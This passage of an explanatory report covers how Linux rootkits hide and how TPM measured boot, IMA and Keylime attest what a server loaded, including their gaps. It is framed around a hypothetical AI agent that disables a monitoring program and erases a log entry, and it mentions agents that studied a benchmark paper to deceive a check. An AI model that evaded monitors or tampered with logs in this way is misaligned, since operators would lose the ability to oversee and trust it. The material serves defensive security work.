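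Until Linux 6.9, rootkits on the common x86-64 processors could hide things by changing the kernel's system call table. A program makes a system call when it asks the kernel to do something, such as read a file, and each type of call has a number. Older kernels looked up that number in the table to find the function that would handle the call. A rootkit could overwrite an entry so that the call went to its own function, which got the real answer and removed whatever the rootkit was meant to hide. Since version 6.9, the kernel has chosen the function through fixed branches in its own code. The table still exists for tracing tools, but changing it has no effect on system calls.

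This stopped the technique only on machines running the newer kernel. PUMAKIT, a rootkit that Elastic described in December 2024, still used it, and its known versions targeted kernels from 4.15 to 5.15. Other rootkits had already begun intercepting functions with the kernel's own tracing features, which don't require the table.

Antivirus scanning was a fragile defence against rootkits. Groenewoud and Sprooten submitted ten rootkits to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines. They then resubmitted the rootkits with trivial changes that shouldn't affect what the programs do. For the kernel rootkit KoviD, the number of engines that flagged it fell from 27 out of 66 to one. Unlike a scanner that looks for known bad files, Tripwire doesn't have to recognise the rootkit, because it checks whether a file differs from the approved version.

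Groenewoud and Sprooten therefore advise defenders to watch for rootkits as they are installed. To catch user-level rootkits, defenders should look for new library files and for changes to the settings that determine which libraries programs load. To catch kernel rootkits, they should record every request to load a module. The record should come from the kernel, because many rootkits bypass the tool administrators normally use to load modules. Linux also marks itself as "tainted" when it loads a module that is unsigned or from outside the official kernel, and it logs the module's name. Here too, defenders can compare two views, the log entry made before any hiding began and the current list of loaded modules. A module that appears in the log but not in the list may be hiding itself.

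Crashes can also be evidence of a rootkit. Kernel rootkits usually have to match a particular kernel version, and a small mistake can leave memory errors in the logs or crash the machine. Some rootkits delete these logs, so it is safer to keep a copy elsewhere. Groenewoud and Sprooten also recommend requiring signatures on modules, limiting programs' privileges and installing updates promptly. They say that no single measure will keep rootkits out. Their advice follows from how the rootkits work, but they don't measure how many real intrusions it would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

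### eBPF and io_uring

Rootkit authors had a reason to avoid kernel modules once defenders began watching for them. eBPF lets an administrator run small programs inside the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. The kernel checks each program before accepting it. A rootkit with enough privileges can use eBPF to change the answers other programs receive from the kernel. It doesn't appear in the list of modules because it doesn't load one. Elastic Security Labs' *Hooked on Linux* adds that eBPF programs can work on machines where rules requiring signed modules would block an ordinary kernel rootkit.

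Investigators have found eBPF rootkits in real attacks since Groenewoud and Sprooten's 2025 study, which described them as demonstrations not yet seen in such attacks. Datadog Security Labs' *Detection primitives for eBPF rootkits* (2026) examines three of these rootkits. VoidLink hides network connections by editing the kernel's response to a request for the list of connections before the requesting program reads it. It combines eBPF with conventional kernel modules, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*. LinkPro hides its own eBPF programs from tools that list them. The rootkit in the Atomic Arch campaign shuts down any debugger that tries to examine a process it protects.

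LinkPro's hiding has a side effect that helps defenders. When Datadog's researchers ran it, the list of eBPF programs stopped at the first hidden one, so harmless programs further down also disappeared. A tool that looked up a program by its ID could still find it. LinkPro had tampered with only one of the ways to find a program, much like the rootkits GhostBuster detected twenty years earlier.

Datadog recommends examining an eBPF program when it is loaded, before it can run and interfere with the inspection. Once a rootkit is running, any list of loaded programs may be false. At load time, the kernel can still identify which special functions the program will call. All three rootkits depend on functions that ordinary monitoring software hardly ever needs, such as one that overwrites another program's memory. This approach requires a sensor that is already running on an uncompromised kernel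 when the rootkit arrives. Datadog sells such a sensor and gives no figures for missed rootkits or false alarms.

io_uring presents a different problem, because a program that uses it doesn't need to falsify anything. Linux introduced it in 2019 to speed up work with files and networks. Instead of making a separate system call for each operation, a program puts many operations in a queue that it shares with the kernel. Security software that watches individual system calls may then see very little, even though the kernel is working normally and would answer questions truthfully.

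The io_uring tools that Groenewoud and Sprooten discuss are experimental, and in 2025 they could read, write and delete files but not start new programs. The monitoring program on the company's server might still have recorded every job, because it logs the commands that start them. A monitor that recorded which files each job opened could have missed a lot. Defenders can log when a program uses io_uring, but finding out which files it touched takes more detailed tracing inside the kernel.

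## How does a TPM report what a machine has loaded?

A TPM reports what a machine has loaded by signing a running summary of hashes that the machine's own software sends it, and doesn't inspect the machine itself. During start-up, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM, which combines it with the earlier hashes in a way that later software can't undo. Another machine can then request the signed summary and compare it with the expected value.

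Recording each component before it runs makes it much harder for a rootkit to falsify the record, because the rootkit's hash is in the TPM before the rootkit can hide anything.

### Measured boot

Suppose the company's server has a TPM. When the server starts, the first code to run is a small piece of firmware called the root of trust for measurement. It hashes the next part of the firmware, sends the hash to the TPM, and only then runs that part. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, and the bootloader for the kernel. Each stage also adds an entry to an event log with the hash and a description of what it measured. This process is called measured boot. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024) describe it for routers and similar equipment in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. They say the aim is to measure all the code involved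 in starting the device, along with any settings that affect security.

The bootloader must measure the kernel before starting it, because an altered kernel that was already running could supply the approved kernel's hash instead of its own.

The company has to assume that the root of trust works correctly, and Fedorkow and colleagues note that the TPM can't guarantee this. The root of trust's code has to be protected in another way, for example by making it unchangeable or accepting only signed updates to it. The TPM also can't check whether a log entry is true. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for an open-source attestation system, explains that the firmware and bootloader have to be trusted to record events accurately.

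A TPM has between eight and 24 Platform Configuration Registers, or PCRs, for these measurements. By convention, most come in pairs, one for code and one for its settings.

| PCR | What the machine measures into it |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Main firmware and its settings |
| 2 and 3 | Drivers for add-in devices and their settings |
| 4 and 5 | Bootloader and its settings |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
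| 7 | Keys and settings for Secure Boot |
| 8 and 9 | Measurements that the bootloader makes, such as parts of the operating system |
| 10 | Measurements that the running operating system makes, such as program files |

Using separate registers means that a firmware update, for example, changes the value in PCR 0 but not the one for the bootloader.

### Adding to a PCR

Each PCR holds only one hash, though it may have to represent thousands of measurements. Software can't write a chosen value into it. It can only ask the TPM to extend the PCR, which means joining the current value to the new measurement, hashing the two together and storing the result:

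new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

After three measurements, m₁, m₂ and m₃, the PCR contains H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃), where H is the hash function and || means placing one value after the other. The PCR's value therefore depends on all three measurements.

As a toy example, let H(x, y) = (7x + y) mod 101, which multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. For simplicity, suppose that the firmware, bootloader and kernel have measurements of 12, 30 and 45, which all go into a single PCR that starts at 0. Altering the bootloader changes its measurement to 31.

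| Component | PCR with the approved bootloader | PCR with the altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 |
| Bootloader | 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, leaving 13 | 7 × 12 + 31 = 115, leaving 14 |
| Kernel | 7 × 13 + 45 = 136, leaving 35 | 7 × 14 + 45 = 143, leaving 42 |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because the second still reflects the altered bootloader. The final value also depends on the order of the measurements. Measuring 30 before 12 would give 84.

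To hide the change, the altered bootloader would need to return the PCR from 42 to 35. This is easy with the toy function, because extending the PCR with a measurement of 44 gives 7 × 42 + 44 = 338, which leaves 35. For a real hash such as SHA-256, nobody has published a practical way to find a measurement that would set the register to a chosen value, and guessing one would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Later software can therefore add any measurement to the history but can't remove earlier ones.

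Restarting the machine clears these PCRs, but it also returns control to the root of trust, which begins measuring again. Fedorkow and colleagues require the two to happen together, because software that could reset the registers without a restart could replace the record with one that hides tampering.

Older chips that follow the TPM 1.2 standard use only the SHA-1 hash function. Researchers have shown how to make two files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a tamperer could make one harmless and one malicious, get the harmless file approved, and install the other. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0, which can use SHA-256.

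### Measured boot and Secure Boot

Measured boot leaves evidence of what ran but doesn't block anything. If the kernel has been altered, the server records the new hash and runs the kernel anyway. Secure Boot is a separate feature that blocks unapproved code. The firmware checks the bootloader's signature and runs the bootloader only if an approved key signed it.

An old bootloader with a known flaw may still have a valid signature and so pass a signature check. According to Keylime's documentation, attackers have succeeded by installing such bootloaders, and vendors can't easily revoke the signing keys without preventing many machines from starting. A server can also use measured boot, which can distinguish the old version from the current one because their hashes differ.

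Measured boot lets whoever receives the evidence decide what is acceptable. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) explain why in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*. Several outside parties may rely on the same server and have different requirements, so no single rule on the server would suit them all. If those parties could set the rule themselves, they could also stop the server from starting.

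### Quotes, nonces and keys

On Wednesday morning the company wants to know what its server loaded before the job went missing from the log. It uses a second machine, out of the agent's reach, as the verifier. The verifier sends the server a nonce, here a fresh random number, and requests the values of certain PCRs. The TPM combines those values with the nonce and signs them inside the chip, producing a signed statement called a quote. The server sends back the quote together with its event log.

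The nonce must be unpredictable as well as new to rule out a replay. As Sailer and colleagues point out, a server that could predict a future nonce could obtain a quote for it while still clean, then send that quote after the tampering. A new nonce also shows only that the signature is recent, and the measurements may be older. If the server has been running since March, a quote signed this morning still reports start-up measurements from March.

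The TPM signs quotes with an attestation key, whose private half never leaves the chip. An altered kernel can request a quote, but changing the quote invalidates the signature. The kernel also can't write a false quote and have the TPM sign it, because the attestation key signs only quotes that the TPM assembled. Fedorkow and colleagues keep the attestation key separate from the key that proves the device's identity, which has to sign data from outside the TPM.

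The verifier still needs to know that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. A TPM normally comes with an endorsement key and a certificate for it from the manufacturer. Whoever approves the attestation key can check that both keys are in the same TPM, for example by encrypting a secret that the TPM will release only if it holds both.

The endorsement certificate shows that the chip is genuine but not which machine it is in, because the standard deliberately leaves out information about the machine. An altered server could therefore pass off a healthy server's quote as its own. To prevent this, Fedorkow and colleagues require manufacturers to put the device's serial number in the certificates for both its identity key and its attestation key. If the altered server proves its own identity but forwards another machine's quote, the serial numbers won't match. Someone could still move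 a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device, so the owner also has to protect the hardware physically.

TPMs will also need new algorithms if quantum computers or the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 make the current ones unsafe. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that sets TPM standards, added support for post-quantum algorithms, including new endorsement certificates, in version 1.07 of its *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification*.

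### Replaying the event log

After checking the signature and the nonce, the verifier replays the log. It starts from 0, repeats every extension in the log and compares the result with the signed PCR value.

In the toy example, suppose that the altered bootloader doesn't change the log. Replaying its entries, 12, 31 and 45, gives 42, which matches the quote. The match shows that the log is complete and unedited, but 31 isn't the reference value for an approved bootloader. If the bootloader instead changes the log to 12, 30 and 45, every entry matches its reference value, but the replay gives 35 and the TPM has signed 42. The server can therefore keep the log in ordinary memory, because the replay will reveal any edit.

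Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting a device if its quote fails any of these checks or arrives too late. The verifier can skip the log if the PCR value matches a known good one. This works for start-up, when the same components normally load in the same order. Once an operating system is running, the order varies and there may be no single correct value, so the verifier has to replay the log and examine each entry. It needs every entry for that PCR, because leaving one out changes the computed value.

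The software's supplier usually provides and signs the reference values. A back door like the one from Thompson's compiler could already be in the software when the supplier computes its hash. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that insider attacks on the systems that build software are especially hard to spot.

### Who does what

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, gives a name to each party in the company's check. The server is the attester, because it produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges that evidence against a policy and issues a result. A relying party, which here could be the billing program, uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to reject a log from a server that failed the check.

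The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for things the evidence can't establish by itself, such as the TPM's ability to keep its signing key secret. The reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. For the kernel, this would probably be the organisation that distributes the operating system, but the company would have to supply the values for its own monitoring program.

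One organisation can have several of these roles. When they are separate, the billing program only has to check the verifier's signature, so it doesn't need to interpret hashes or store information about every supplier. But it then depends on the verifier, and anyone who can change the verifier's policy can make an altered server pass. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party could first ask the verifier to attest to its own state.

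The billing program can get the verifier's result in two ways. In the passport model, the server obtains a signed result from the verifier and presents it when needed. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the billing program, which forwards it to the verifier. With the passport model, the server may present the same result repeatedly, so the billing program needs to check how old the result is.

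The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) defines attestation broadly, as determining that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and is running known software without unauthorised modifications. Measured boot supports a narrower claim about what the machine loaded at start-up. The company's monitoring program starts after the kernel, so a quote that covers only the boot process provides no evidence about that program.

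### Measuring files with IMA

In 2004, Sailer and colleagues at IBM extended measurement to programs with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) for Linux. An operating system is harder to measure than the boot process because it keeps loading programs and libraries in an unpredictable order. In IMA, the kernel hashes each program or shared library before it can run, and each kernel module before loading it. The kernel adds each new hash to an ordered list in its memory and extends a PCR with it. A verifier can replay this list just as it replays the boot log.

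Measuring scripts takes extra work. The kernel can recognise a program because the system marks its memory as executable, but a script is a text file that another program reads. The researchers therefore modified bash, a common Linux command interpreter, to request a measurement before reading any script or settings file. Other interpreters would need similar changes.

IMA measures the files that a machine actually loads, although a program has to request measurements of its own settings files. Tripwire instead checks a list of files that an administrator has chosen. Sailer and colleagues thought such a check was insufficient when the people running the server might be untrustworthy, because every file on the list could be intact while a web server loaded its settings from a different file.

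Hashing every file each time it loads would be slow, so IMA caches its results and hashes a file again only if the file may have changed. In the researchers' tests, more than 99.9% of measurement requests needed no new hash, and each of these added only 0.08 microseconds. Recording a new file took about 5.4 milliseconds, because the kernel had to extend the TPM. The measurement list grew to about 250 entries on a typical web server and 500 to 600 on a desktop machine after a week. An earlier design, Terra, hashed a 4-gigabyte disk partition in blocks and produced about 20 megabytes of hashes. These hashes were also harder to interpret, since a changed block doesn't directly identify the changed file.

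The prototype also watched for attempts to bypass measurement, such as changing a file after it was measured but before it was used, or writing directly to kernel memory through a special interface. It let these actions proceed but extended the PCR with a random number, which it then discarded. The list could no longer reproduce the PCR value, so the server failed every attestation until it restarted.

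Sailer and colleagues tested IMA with lrk5, a Linux rootkit. They measured a clean system, installed the rootkit and measured the system again. The rootkit replaced syslogd, the program that writes the system's logs, with an altered version. The original syslogd was entry 110 on the list, and the altered one appeared as entry 525 with a different hash. An agent that replaced the company's monitoring program would leave similar evidence.

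This example involves only one rootkit, and Tripwire could also have detected the changed file. But IMA extended the PCR with a measurement of the altered program before it ran, so a later kernel change that hid the alteration from Tripwire couldn't remove the measurement.

A restart could remove the record of an altered program, however. Suppose the server passes a check on Monday, runs an altered program on Tuesday and restarts with clean software before Wednesday's check. It will pass that check too. Sailer and colleagues suggest using a TPM counter that can only increase. The firmware would increase it at every start, and the kernel would include its value in the measurement list. The verifier would then know that the server had restarted, although it still wouldn't know what had run on Tuesday.

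Like other hash checks, IMA also can't judge data that is supposed to change, such as the company's job log.

### How Keylime repeats the check

IMA's list is useful only if somebody requests it, and Keylime automates those requests for a group of machines. Each machine runs a small client program, which Keylime calls an agent, though it is not an AI agent. The client sends the TPM's public keys to a service called the registrar. A separate verifier then collects evidence from the client at regular intervals and compares it with the owner's policy.

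The evidence includes a quote, the boot log and the IMA list. The verifier checks the quote's signature and replays both records, then compares their entries with the reference values. An altered kernel could produce a false IMA list, so the verifier must confirm from the boot log that the machine started an approved kernel before relying on the list.

The client program only passes the evidence along, so the company doesn't need to trust it to report the measurements accurately. If the client edits the list, the replay will fail. But the client could still give the wrong name for its machine. According to Keylime's documentation, Keylime doesn't check a machine's identity by default, so the owner has to confirm that the endorsement key belongs to the right server or set up another way to identify it.

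The TPM doesn't check which program is sending it a measurement. Malicious software with enough access could therefore add false entries to the end of the IMA list. This wouldn't hide an unapproved program that IMA had already measured, because that program's entry would still be on the list.

When a machine fails attestation, Keylime can alert the owner or trigger a response, such as withdrawing the machine's access to encrypted data. An attacker might try to make a healthy machine fail so that other systems cut it off. Keylime's threat model counts this as a successful attack, along with making an altered machine pass.

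### A test on rented servers

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly such a response could work in a bare-metal cloud, where customers rent whole physical servers and may receive one that a previous customer has tampered with. The researchers' system, Bolted, kept each new server on an isolated network until Keylime had checked its firmware. Attestation added about 25% to server preparation time, but the total stayed under four minutes with the researchers' preferred firmware.

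Keylime continued to check the servers while they ran. To simulate a violation, the researchers ran a script that wasn't on the list of approved files. Keylime detected it in under one second and signaled the other servers to stop accepting the affected server's encryption key. The other servers closed their encrypted connections to it about three seconds after detection, so the affected server didn't have to cooperate.

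The researchers also looked for a slowdown by compiling the Linux kernel, a job that reads and runs many files. They set IMA to measure every program that ran and every file the root account read, and still saw no noticeable effect.

The servers in this test had no hardware TPMs, so the researchers used software ones, with delays based on measurements from a machine with a real TPM. The timings are therefore probably realistic. The script did nothing to conceal itself, and IMA recorded it without stopping it from running. Isolating a server in three seconds is fast, but a script could delete a line from a log in much less time.

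## What can a valid attestation fail to show?

A valid attestation may not show that approved software is safe, that nothing has changed since it loaded, or even that the evidence came from the right machine. A TPM's signature covers very little by itself, and the verifier has to assume the rest.

Suppose the company's server passes every check on Wednesday morning. The quote has a valid signature and the right nonce, the boot log and the IMA list reproduce the signed PCR values, and every entry matches a reference value. The verifier knows that something holding the attestation key, presumably the TPM, signed those values after the verifier chose the nonce. If the TPM works correctly, the records also contain every measurement it received for those PCRs since the last restart, in order. But the verifier still has to trust the software that made each measurement.

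*Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) treats attestation as a game. The attacker alters parts of a machine and may later repair them, while the defender decides what to measure and when. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the machine while it is altered. A verifier that rejected every machine would never lose but would be useless, so false alarms matter as well as missed changes.

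### Approved software with flaws

An agent could exploit a bug in approved software without changing any file. For example, if the company's monitoring program skipped jobs whose commands contained certain characters, the agent could avoid monitoring by including those characters in its command, and every hash would still match.

Thomas and colleagues deal with this problem in a computer that rewrites and filters messages before passing them from a restricted network to a more open one. A malicious message could take control of the program that reads it and make it mishandle later messages. The researchers therefore wrote the programs in OCaml, a language that prevents many memory errors. They also start a new process for each message and end it afterwards, so that a bad message can't affect the next one. This second measure wouldn't work for the kernel, which can't restart for every request.

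If the company fixes the bug but leaves the old version's hash on its approved list, an agent could also reinstall that version and still pass. Removing outdated hashes prevents this for known flaws, if the old version leaves an entry when it runs. For unknown flaws, attestation can only confirm that the server is running the same flawed program as everyone else.

### Changes after loading

If an agent alters a program's memory after IMA has hashed its file, the file and its entry on IMA's list stay the same. The list also can't guarantee a file's current state, according to Keylime's documentation, because the file may have changed since the machine last opened it.

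The list also doesn't show whether a program is still running. If the monitoring program started in March and an agent shut it down on Tuesday night, the March entry would still be there on Wednesday.

MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from a US non-profit research organisation, treats a program's static identity and its behaviour while running as separate layers. Evidence about the running behaviour has to come from checks on software in memory.

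Another approach is to measure a program again just before it does something sensitive. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) applies this to programs that use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that can attest to what was loaded into it. A separate service hashes the program's code when the program calls the TEE, and a remote verifier checks the result. In the prototype, setting up a connection this way took a median of 1.3 seconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted connection. That might be acceptable before releasing a secret, but not for an operation that happens hundreds of times a second. The program could also change right after the check.

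A passing check shows little about the past either, since a restart clears the TPM's record of an altered program. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes a partial remedy, storing evidence from past attestations so that an auditor can replay it. The stored evidence also allows "what if" checks, so if the company learned in June that an approved program had a flaw, it could look for servers that had loaded that program in May. But stored evidence can't reveal a program that ran and disappeared between two collections.

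### Files that leave no entry

IMA measures only the files that its policy covers, and a policy can leave out entire file systems. Files left out have no entry in the measurement log. According to Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, the owner can also list paths for which the verifier won't compare hashes. IMA may still record entries for files on those paths, but the verifier ignores them. Some of these exclusions are reasonable, because a log or temporary file would otherwise fail almost every check.

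The verifier can at least find out which IMA policy the server started with, because Thomas and colleagues hash the policy during start-up and extend a PCR with the result. An intact kernel only lets software add rules to the policy, and the new rules can't override earlier ones.

They also configured the TPM to use its attestation key only if the PCRs show an approved start-up. In tests, they modified each component measured at start-up, including the kernel and the IMA policy. Each time, the PCR values changed and the machine couldn't sign evidence with the key. Signed evidence therefore shows that a server started with the approved policy, but somebody still has to decide whether that policy covers enough files.

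When an interpreter, such as the program that runs Python code, receives a script as input, IMA may measure only the interpreter and not the script. Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, described this and other gaps to the Linux kernel's integrity mailing list in February 2025, after testing IMA with Keylime. This gap matters for agents because they often work by writing and running scripts.

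Measuring every file that an interpreter reads could produce an unmanageable number of entries, because the kernel can't easily distinguish code from data. Linux 6.14 added a way for an interpreter to check a script with the kernel before running it, which lets IMA measure the script. But developers have to add this check to each interpreter, and an agent that can write its own interpreter can leave it out. IMA could still record the new interpreter as an unapproved program.

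Wang also found that IMA's list isn't a complete history of what ran. IMA normally doesn't add another entry when a program runs again, and in Wang's tests it could fail to record a rollback to an outdated version that it had already measured. Removing the old hash from the approved list wouldn't reveal the rollback if the verifier had already accepted the earlier entry.

One possible fix is to make measurements expire, so that IMA measures files again after a set time. In the exchange that Wang (2025) quotes, IMA's maintainer, Mimi Zohar, wrote that developers had discussed the idea but nobody had submitted code for it. Zohar welcomed a contribution.

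### Keylime in practice

Wang's experiments used a simulated deployment and were probably part of *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (2025), a case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the study found that unexpected operating system updates made machines fail attestation when nobody had attacked them. The study also identified five weaknesses that could let an attacker avoid detection by IMA.

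An update can change the hashes of many programs, and the verifier can't distinguish the update from tampering until somebody adds the new hashes to the policy. An automatic response like the one Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues tested could then disconnect every server that installed a routine update.

*DR@FT*, a 2010 paper, criticised existing attestation methods for coping poorly with software installations and changes to security policies. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (Sturmann and Peters, 2025) still listed policy generation and update handling among the gaps that make attestation hard to use.

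Sasaki and colleagues report that dynamically generated policies mitigate the problems that Ruffin and colleagues found. This makes sense for updates, because the verifier can receive the new hashes when the software changes. But dynamic policies probably can't fix every missed change, because a better list of expected hashes doesn't help when IMA hasn't made a log entry. Wang had told the kernel developers that some of the problems might be impossible to solve entirely outside the kernel.

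Generating policies automatically also creates a new target. If an agent can get an altered program into the files the company uses to compute its reference values, the verifier will accept that program everywhere. Keylime's documentation recommends creating the policy on an encrypted computer that is permanently isolated from the internet. But the policy has to keep up with updates, so the company must either move them to the isolated computer by hand or choose between a safer policy and a more current one.

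### The kernel that runs IMA

IMA is part of the kernel, so an altered kernel can stop IMA from measuring or make it record false hashes. If IMA stops measuring, the list will look to the verifier like that of a server that hasn't loaded anything new.

Designs based on IMA mostly deal with this by assuming that the kernel is intact. Keylime's threat model lets the attacker control a machine's files and memory, except for the parts that produce the evidence, which for IMA include the kernel. Sasaki and colleagues assume that an attacker can't modify the kernel after start-up. *PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) reviews several extensions of IMA, including ones that cover containers and additional text files, and concludes that they all still depend on a correct kernel.

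Thomas and colleagues allow for an attacker who can alter the running kernel and quickly restore it. They add a program that checks the kernel's memory, and it detected a rootkit loaded as a kernel module. But that program also gets its information from the kernel, and it relies on IMA to ensure that nobody has replaced it. The researchers showed that a corrupted kernel can disable IMA, which could let an attacker replace the checking program with one that always reports good results.

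They exclude this attack by assuming that the attacker hasn't tailored the corruption to the details of their attestation system. They also analysed a model of the system without such restrictions, where the attacker can corrupt and repair any component at any time, and found ways to defeat the system.

This assumption may be reasonable for ordinary malware, but it is harder to defend for AI agents, which can read documentation quickly. In the Hugging Face incident, agents studied the paper describing their benchmark and worked on ways to deceive a check they expected to face. This doesn't show that they could have written a kernel rootkit tailored to a particular attestation system, but the system's obscurity wouldn't be much protection.

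One countermeasure is to move the measuring software out of the kernel. Mao and Chang describe several systems that put it in a TEE, including TZ-IMA, which moves IMA's measurement functions there. They also note that researchers have found exploitable flaws in TEEs. Thomas and colleagues recommend running the kernel checker in a separate virtual machine.

If an agent runs an unapproved program to attack the kernel, IMA may still measure that program before the attack succeeds. The evidence is much weaker if the agent exploits a flaw in software that is already running, because the agent may not need to load a new file for IMA to measure.

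### A genuine quote from another machine

An altered server may also forward the verifier's request, including the fresh nonce, to a healthy machine and return that machine's quote as its own. Bryan Parno called this a cuckoo attack in 2008.

The verifier needs to know which key belongs to which machine. According to Keylime's documentation, the TPM standard requires this link before anyone trusts a quote but provides no built-in way to make it. The company can use the manufacturer's certificates with serial numbers, or an inventory that matches each server to its TPM key.

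If the company records the right key before an agent gains access, forwarding a request to another physical TPM will fail, because that TPM can't sign with the recorded key. But if the server has already been altered at enrolment and the company accepts whatever key it supplies, every later quote may be valid but describe another machine.

Sasaki and colleagues use a different method for programs that rely on TEEs. Their attestation service and the program's TEE each derive a secret key from the processor and the identity of their code. The keys match only if both are on the same machine, so evidence from another machine fails the check. The researchers modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool for mathematically checking security protocols, and found no successful relay attack. The result applies to the protocol as modelled, which assumes a trusted attestation service and an intact kernel.

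Virtual machines make this problem harder, because they often have virtual TPMs implemented in software. According to Keylime's documentation, virtual TPMs have no certification programme, and most of those that hypervisors supply no longer derive their trust from a hardware chip. Customers usually have to rely on the cloud provider's assurance that its virtual TPMs work correctly. Some providers help customers confirm which virtual TPM is theirs. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers look up a particular virtual machine's endorsement key.

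A malicious hypervisor could also clone a virtual machine along with its virtual TPM and mix messages from the two copies, so that the verifier attributes one copy's quotes to the other. The manufacturer's key would then no longer identify a single device, so the company would need another way to tie each quote to one running copy.

### Flaws in the verifier and the TPM

The company also has to trust the verifier's code. Keylime's *Threat Model* lists fresh nonces as the protection against replays. But the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-6420 Detail* describes a flaw that made the verifier use a fixed value instead. Someone with root access to a monitored machine could collect valid quotes in advance and use them to hide a later compromise. The flaw affected only Keylime's push model, in which machines send their evidence without waiting for the verifier to contact them. INCIBE's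 *CVE-2026-6420* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.3 out of 10.

An earlier flaw affected the signature check. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-3674* (2023), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reports that when a quote's signature didn't validate, Keylime's verifier logged an error but didn't mark the machine as untrusted. Red Hat rated the severity as low. Both flaws were in the software that checked the TPM's evidence, so the owner could have been left unprotected even if the TPM worked perfectly.

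Anyone who obtains a TPM's attestation key can sign false PCR values, and the signature will be valid. In *TPM-FAIL* (2020), Moghimi and colleagues recovered signing keys from TPMs by measuring small differences in how long the TPMs took to sign data. An attacker with local access needed 4 to 20 minutes to recover a key from Intel's firmware TPM, which runs on the computer's main chipset instead of a separate chip.

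*A Bad Dream* (Han and colleagues, 2018) exploited flaws in how some machines handled sleep mode. Software could reset the PCRs and fill them with false measurements, even though only a restart should clear them. In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob and colleagues extracted the secrets of AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the processor's power supply during a few hours of physical access.

An agent that can only issue commands couldn't carry out the AMD attack, which required opening the machine, but the other two attacks didn't require this. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with new firmware, and owners can reject quotes from TPMs with known vulnerabilities. If someone may have extracted a key, the company also has to replace it, because a firmware update doesn't make a stolen key secret again.

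### What a TPM with IMA reveals in the four cases

In each case below, the company's verifier has the right key for the server and works correctly, and nobody has broken the TPM.

| What the agent did | What the evidence shows | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a program file | The altered program's hash, once the program has loaded | Both policies cover the file, the kernel was intact when the program loaded, and the server hasn't restarted since |
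| Changed the running kernel | Usually nothing, although a malicious kernel module or attack program may leave an entry | IMA measured the module or program before it could interfere |
| Changed data or settings | A new hash for a settings file, but usually nothing useful for a log | IMA's policy covers the settings file, and a program has opened it since the change |
| Misused valid permissions | Nothing unusual, unless the agent also loaded an unapproved file | No assumption about the software makes up for missing information about the permission's purpose |

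The evidence is strongest for a changed program file, which IMA can also block from running. Thomas and colleagues used this blocking mode for their message-handling programs and attestation tools. They replaced each message-handling component with a malicious version, and their attestation system detected every replacement that they hadn't reversed before the check.

Settings files need more care, because a program may read its settings once and keep them in memory for months. Thomas and colleagues used separate tools to hash their settings files at each attestation. Hashing the files this way reveals a change even if no program has opened the file, but it misses an edit the agent has already reversed. It also doesn't help with the company's job log, which has no fixed reference value.

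Attestation can help prevent misuse of permissions. Thomas and colleagues use SELinux, a Linux feature that can restrict even programs with root access, and measure its policy at start-up. The company could use a similar policy to stop the agent from pausing the monitoring program, and a quote could confirm that the server started with that policy. But if the agent needs permission to pause monitoring during maintenance, the quote can't show whether maintenance was taking place on Tuesday night.

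## Can a running system be checked after it has started?

Defenders can check a running system by reading its memory and comparing the contents with what an unaltered system's memory should contain. This runtime integrity check can reveal a change that exists only in memory, which file measurements usually miss. But the result depends on how the checker reads the memory, and it applies only to the moment of the check.

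The easiest place to put a checker is inside the kernel. The Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG) is a module that administrators can load into a wide range of Linux kernels without modifying them. It checks the kernel's code, the loaded modules (including LKRG itself), some processor settings and the kernel's records of running processes (Solar Designer, 2025, *Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG) 1.0*). A rootkit that controls the kernel may be able to disable or deceive LKRG, and the kernel checker that Thomas and colleagues used has the same weakness. Other designs therefore put the checker where the kernel can't reach it.

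### Reading memory from a separate processor

*Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) put the checker on an expansion card with its own processor. The card could read the machine's main memory without help from the main processor or the kernel. It sent its reports to a laptop over a separate cable, so a rootkit couldn't block or edit them on the way. If the reports stopped, the laptop could alert an administrator.

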